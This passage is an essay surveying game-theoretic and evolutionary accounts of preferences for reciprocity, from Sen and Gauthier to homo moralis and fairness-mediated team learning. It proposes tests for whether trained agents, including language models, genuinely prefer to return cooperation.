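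Sen also proposed meta-rankings, which rank whole rankings of actions. A smoker who would rather not enjoy smoking ranks their own taste below one they don't have. In a prisoner's dilemma, players can ask what preferences they would like the other player to have, then consider having those preferences themselves or acting as if they did. If both act as if they preferred mutual cooperation, they do better than two selfish players.

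*Preference over preferences* gives a formal model in which preferring a preference means preferring to behave as if one held it. *Beyond Homo Economicus* (2026) tries to build Sen's idea into reinforcement learning. Each agent's reward combines its own payoff with a "meta" term, using weights that change over time. But each agent still has only one reward at any moment, and the formula includes no way for it to choose between the different rewards it could have.

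### Gauthier's conditional cooperator

David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that self-interest gives an agent reason to change how it makes decisions. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action that brings it the most utility. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those it expects to do the same, even if it could gain by defecting. McClennen explains in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988) that the constrained maximiser has more opportunities to gain, because others exclude straightforward maximisers from cooperative arrangements.

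The standard objection is that an agent would do even better by appearing to be a constrained maximiser and then defecting. Gauthier replied that people can judge each other's dispositions fairly reliably, though not perfectly. A simple model gives an idea of how reliable these judgements need to be.

Suppose strangers play one round with b = 3 and c = 1. Some are conditional cooperators, who recognise each other 80 per cent of the time and otherwise defect. The rest are pretenders, who always defect but sometimes pass as cooperators. If half the population are conditional cooperators, they earn more than the pretenders as long as pretenders fool them less than 40 per cent of the time. If only a tenth are conditional cooperators, the limit is about 13 per cent. Gauthier's argument therefore works best where cooperators are already common.

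A second objection is that an agent may have good reason to acquire a disposition but no good reason to act on it once its partner has cooperated. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, gives Gauthier's position that if it is rational to acquire the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Critics such as Derek Parfit rejected this inference. Gauthier had dropped constrained maximisation by 2013.

McClennen's alternative is an agent that resolves to cooperate and then prefers to cooperate when the time comes. The agent chooses the act it most prefers, although it would prefer the outcome of defecting if it compared the outcomes alone. On this account, a rule of reciprocity can be a real preference, but one about how to act towards a particular partner.

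### When selection favours such preferences

Economists study a formal version of Gauthier's problem, called the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. Agents choose whatever gives them the most utility, but they reproduce according to their material payoffs. A utility bonus for returning cooperation therefore affects an agent's reproduction only by changing what the agent does and how others treat it.

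Similarly, training adjusts an agent's network according to the rewards the agent earns, but the agent's behaviour depends on what it has learned to pursue.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, let selection act on preferences in two-player games. They found that if players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. If they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material payoffs, and every strict equilibrium (one where a player who changes strategy alone does worse) is stable.

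Suppose everyone in a one-round donation game is selfish, defects and earns nothing. If preferences are visible, mutants that cooperate only with players who share their preferences earn 2 points from each other and lose nothing to the others, so they spread. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) compares this to a secret handshake and notes that visible preferences work as commitments. If preferences are hidden, a mutant that cooperates loses a point in every encounter with a selfish player, and selection removes it.

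Hidden preferences for reciprocity can survive in a long game, where returning cooperation is also an equilibrium for selfish players. In the game with δ = 0.2, these preferences lower the agent's payoff, so selection would favour a selfish rival that can recognise the short game and defect.

Cooperation can spread even when players rarely see each other's preferences. Suppose a player sees its partner's preferences clearly in 1 per cent of encounters. Mutants that cooperate only when they see another mutant earn 0.02 points on average from each other, which is enough to invade a population of defectors. Dekel and colleagues proved more generally that any chance of observing preferences, however small, can destabilise an inefficient strict equilibrium. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that this depends on the occasional signals being clear. If every signal is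 almost uninformative, all strict equilibria remain stable, however often players receive signals.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, argue more broadly that selection need not favour agents who simply maximise their payoffs. In almost every game, an agent can benefit from some distortion of its preferences because of how others respond to it. In some games, that distortion could be spite rather than kindness.

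Much of this depends on honest signals. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) points out that these models are vulnerable to mimics that signal a preference for cooperation and then defect on cooperators. In its own model, the abilities to deceive and to detect deception evolve along with preferences, and in almost all games only efficient outcomes can be stable. This gives Gauthier some support, though a population need not reach a stable state.

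Being able to choose partners doesn't guarantee that cooperative preferences win. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that preferences for the highest joint payoff can fail to prevail, and so can selfish preferences.

### Partly moral preferences

Preferences can also survive unseen if similar agents tend to meet. In 2013 the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull analysed this case, which biologists and economists call assortative matching. They found that selection favours an agent they named *homo moralis*, whose utility combines its own payoff with the payoff it would get if its partner acted as it does:

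utility = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × (own payoff if both players did what I do)

κ is the degree of morality. Selection favours a κ equal to the degree of assortativity, which is roughly how much more likely individuals of a rare type are to meet each other than other individuals are to meet them.

In the one-round donation game, cooperating lowers the first term by (1 − κ)c and raises the second by κ(b − c). The total change is κb − c, so the agent cooperates when κ exceeds c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the agent cooperates only if similar agents meet often enough to make κ greater than one third.

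This threshold doesn't depend on what the partner does, so an agent with κ = 0.5 would cooperate even with a partner it knew would defect. In a single round, assortative matching can therefore produce a moral preference without reciprocity. In a repeated game, the agent would compare whole strategies by how well they do when both players use them, and could choose one that retaliates.

### Selection among learning objectives

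The models above mostly leave out how agents learn to act on their preferences. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) let selection act on what learners try to maximise. Each learner has a memory-one strategy, which it repeatedly compares with a slightly different one. A selfish learner switches if the new strategy would raise its own payoff.

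The alternative, fairness-mediated team learning, has two objectives. The learner mostly tries to raise the players' total payoff when their payoffs are close, and to narrow the gap when they are far apart.

McAvoy and colleagues first ran 100,000 pairs from random starting strategies in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Pairs of selfish learners reached mutual cooperation only about 6 per cent of the time, and most ended up defecting. When a selfish learner was paired with a team learner, most pairs ended up cooperating.

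Team learners could also escape from mutual defection. When both players defect, they earn nothing, so the team learner occasionally cooperates to try to raise the total. If its partner exploits this, the gap between their earnings widens and the team learner tries to close it. It ends up cooperating conditionally, which gives the selfish partner a reason to cooperate too. Two selfish learners that started from mutual defection never escaped it.

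Both objectives were necessary. Learners given only the total-payoff objective tended to cooperate unconditionally while their selfish partners defected, and those given only the fairness objective got equal but low payoffs.

McAvoy and colleagues then treated the two learning rules as competing types, whose success depended on their payoffs after a set number of learning steps. In the donation game, selfish learning won with fewer than about 20 steps. Between about 20 and 60 steps, either rule could win if it was common enough at the start. With more than about 60, team learning took over even from a starting share of one in a thousand. A team learner loses points at first while its partner learns to cooperate, so its rule succeeds only if selection acts late enough.

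Team learning also won in every tested version of the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt, and in snowdrift games where steady cooperation is best. Selfish learning could survive in snowdrift games where taking turns is best, because selfish learners already reached high average payoffs there.

The same objective led to different behaviour in different games. In a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = −1, T = 9 and P = 0, two players earn most by taking turns defecting, and pairs with a team learner usually did so. A rule of always cooperating would have earned them less. This is good evidence that an objective can carry over to games where a rule about moves would not work as well.

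Team learning succeeded even though partners couldn't see its objective. But they did adapt to its strategy, and in the model they can calculate exactly what each change would earn. The contest also included only two rules, and neither was the equivalent of Gauthier's pretender, a learner that encourages cooperation as team learning does and then exploits it.

McAvoy and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played against computer programs. One program was generous and the other extortionate, but participants earned most by always cooperating, whichever program they faced. On average, they cooperated in 31 per cent of the first three rounds. By the last three rounds, cooperation had risen to 85 per cent with the generous program but was still only 33 per cent with the extortionate one, whereas selfish learning would have raised it with both.

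When participants knew in advance that they were playing a computer, the difference disappeared. The incentives were the same, so people had probably been giving up money to avoid an unfair result with another person. This is better evidence of a preference than cooperation alone, because people gave up a known benefit for a reason that researchers could add or remove.

### Four tests for a trained agent

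The simplest test, which McClennen describes, is whether an agent cooperates in a known last round, where defecting earns more. Gauthier's straightforward and constrained maximisers may both play tit-for-tat in a long game, but only a constrained maximiser cooperates in the last round, and only if it expects its partner to be one too.

Some language models cooperate in the last round of a game, including the two Claude models in Affonso's experiments and the small open models that Liu and colleagues tested. They may prefer to cooperate, but they may also be acting from habit or failing to understand that the other player can't respond afterward. Once researchers have checked that a model knows which move would earn it more, they could increase how much it gives up by cooperating to see whether it ever stops.

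In the second test, the agent chooses a program to play for it. This gets closer to a meta-preference, because the agent decides how it will be represented before any move comes up. But a selfish agent may also choose a reciprocator if partners can see the choice. Suppose the game has b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.2. The partner plays tit-for-tat, but defects from the start if it can see that it faces a defector.

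| Program chosen | Expected points if the choice is hidden | Expected points if the choice is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Always-defect | 3 | 0 |

A selfish agent should choose a reciprocator as its representative only when the choice is visible. An agent that values reciprocity enough should choose the reciprocator whether or not the choice is visible, provided it cares about its representative's moves as well as its own. Ordinary tournaments can't test this, because the model makes every move itself.

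The third test offers the agent points to give up its rule in future games. An agent that values reciprocity should refuse if the offer is too small. But an agent, like Sen's smoker, could have a preference and be glad to lose it, so accepting doesn't prove that it had no preference. Ordinary retraining can't replace this test because it changes a model without giving it a choice, as when Piche and colleagues trained cooperative models to be greedy.

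The last test compares what an agent says with what it does. Sen argued that choices reveal at most one of a person's rankings, so we need introspection and conversation to learn about the others. Such evidence is harder to interpret with language models, because training shapes both their statements and their moves, and a model may have learned to praise fairness without learning to act fairly.

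The results so far are discouraging. The agents in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* did not always act on their stated beliefs. Piche and colleagues' greedy models sent honest messages, but these did not predict whether the models would share. In a more demanding test, researchers would ask a model how much it would give up to return cooperation, then check the answer in a separate conversation with real choices and unfamiliar payoffs.

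### Could it just be a policy that responds to history?

A sceptic can reply that none of this requires a preference. A network takes in the history of the game and produces a move. If training has taught it to cooperate after cooperation, even in a last round, then that policy explains its behaviour, and calling it a preference adds nothing to the explanation.

One answer is to define preferences by choices, as the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains that he wanted to remove any reference to mental states, and that most economists haven't followed him. On his definition, the sceptic's policy would be a preference as long as its choices were consistent.

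This answer is too easy, because for any policy we can write down a utility function that gives 1 for the move the policy makes and 0 for every other move. Tit-for-tat would then maximise its utility, but so would a program that chooses its moves by the day of the week. Sen similarly complained that under such definitions, an egoist and an altruist both appear to maximise their own utility.

The two explanations make different predictions when the history stays the same but the consequences of the moves change. Suppose a partner has just helped, and the agent now faces a last round with three options. If it makes the usual cooperative move, it still loses 1 point, but the partner no longer benefits. If it makes a move that never appeared in training, it also loses 1 point, but the partner gains 3. It can also do nothing.

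An agent that has only learned to answer one move with another should choose the usual move. An agent that values returning a benefit should choose the new one, provided that returning the benefit is worth more than a point to it. It should also do nothing when the partner has not helped, because otherwise it may just like helping everyone. Researchers could then tell the agent that its partner's points will be thrown away, much as participants in the human experiment were told that they were playing a computer. If the agent cares about its partner's payoff, it should stop giving.

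To pass this test, the policy has to work out which action benefits the partner and weigh that benefit against the payoff it gives up. The sceptic can still say that the policy is responding to payoffs as well as to history, but this weighing plays the same role in explaining behaviour as a preference does. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether a preference must also be a mental state, and philosophers disagree about whether economists' concept of preference requires this.

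The most convincing evidence of a preference would be a single value that predicts different kinds of choices. Suppose an agent values each returned cooperation at 0.8 points. In a known last round, it should return cooperation if doing so loses it less than 0.8 points. In the game with δ = 0.2, which lasts 1.25 rounds on average, returning cooperation is worth an extra 1 point to it. Always defecting would earn it half a point more, so it should require at least another half point per game to switch.

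| Choice | Selfish calculator | Habit of returning cooperation | Values each returned cooperation at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return cooperation in the last round and lose 0.5 | no | yes | yes |
| Return cooperation in the last round and lose 1.5 | no | yes | no |
| Become a defector in short games for 0.3 a game | yes | no prediction | no |
| Become a defector in short games for 0.7 a game | yes | no prediction | yes |

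Researchers could estimate the 0.8 from last-round choices alone and use it to predict how many points it would take for an agent to change its answer when offered a change to the rule. A policy that had only learned how to respond to past moves would have no reason to change its answer at half a point. If an agent did so without training on such offers, a preference for reciprocity would explain the result, while the sceptic would have to treat it as a coincidence.
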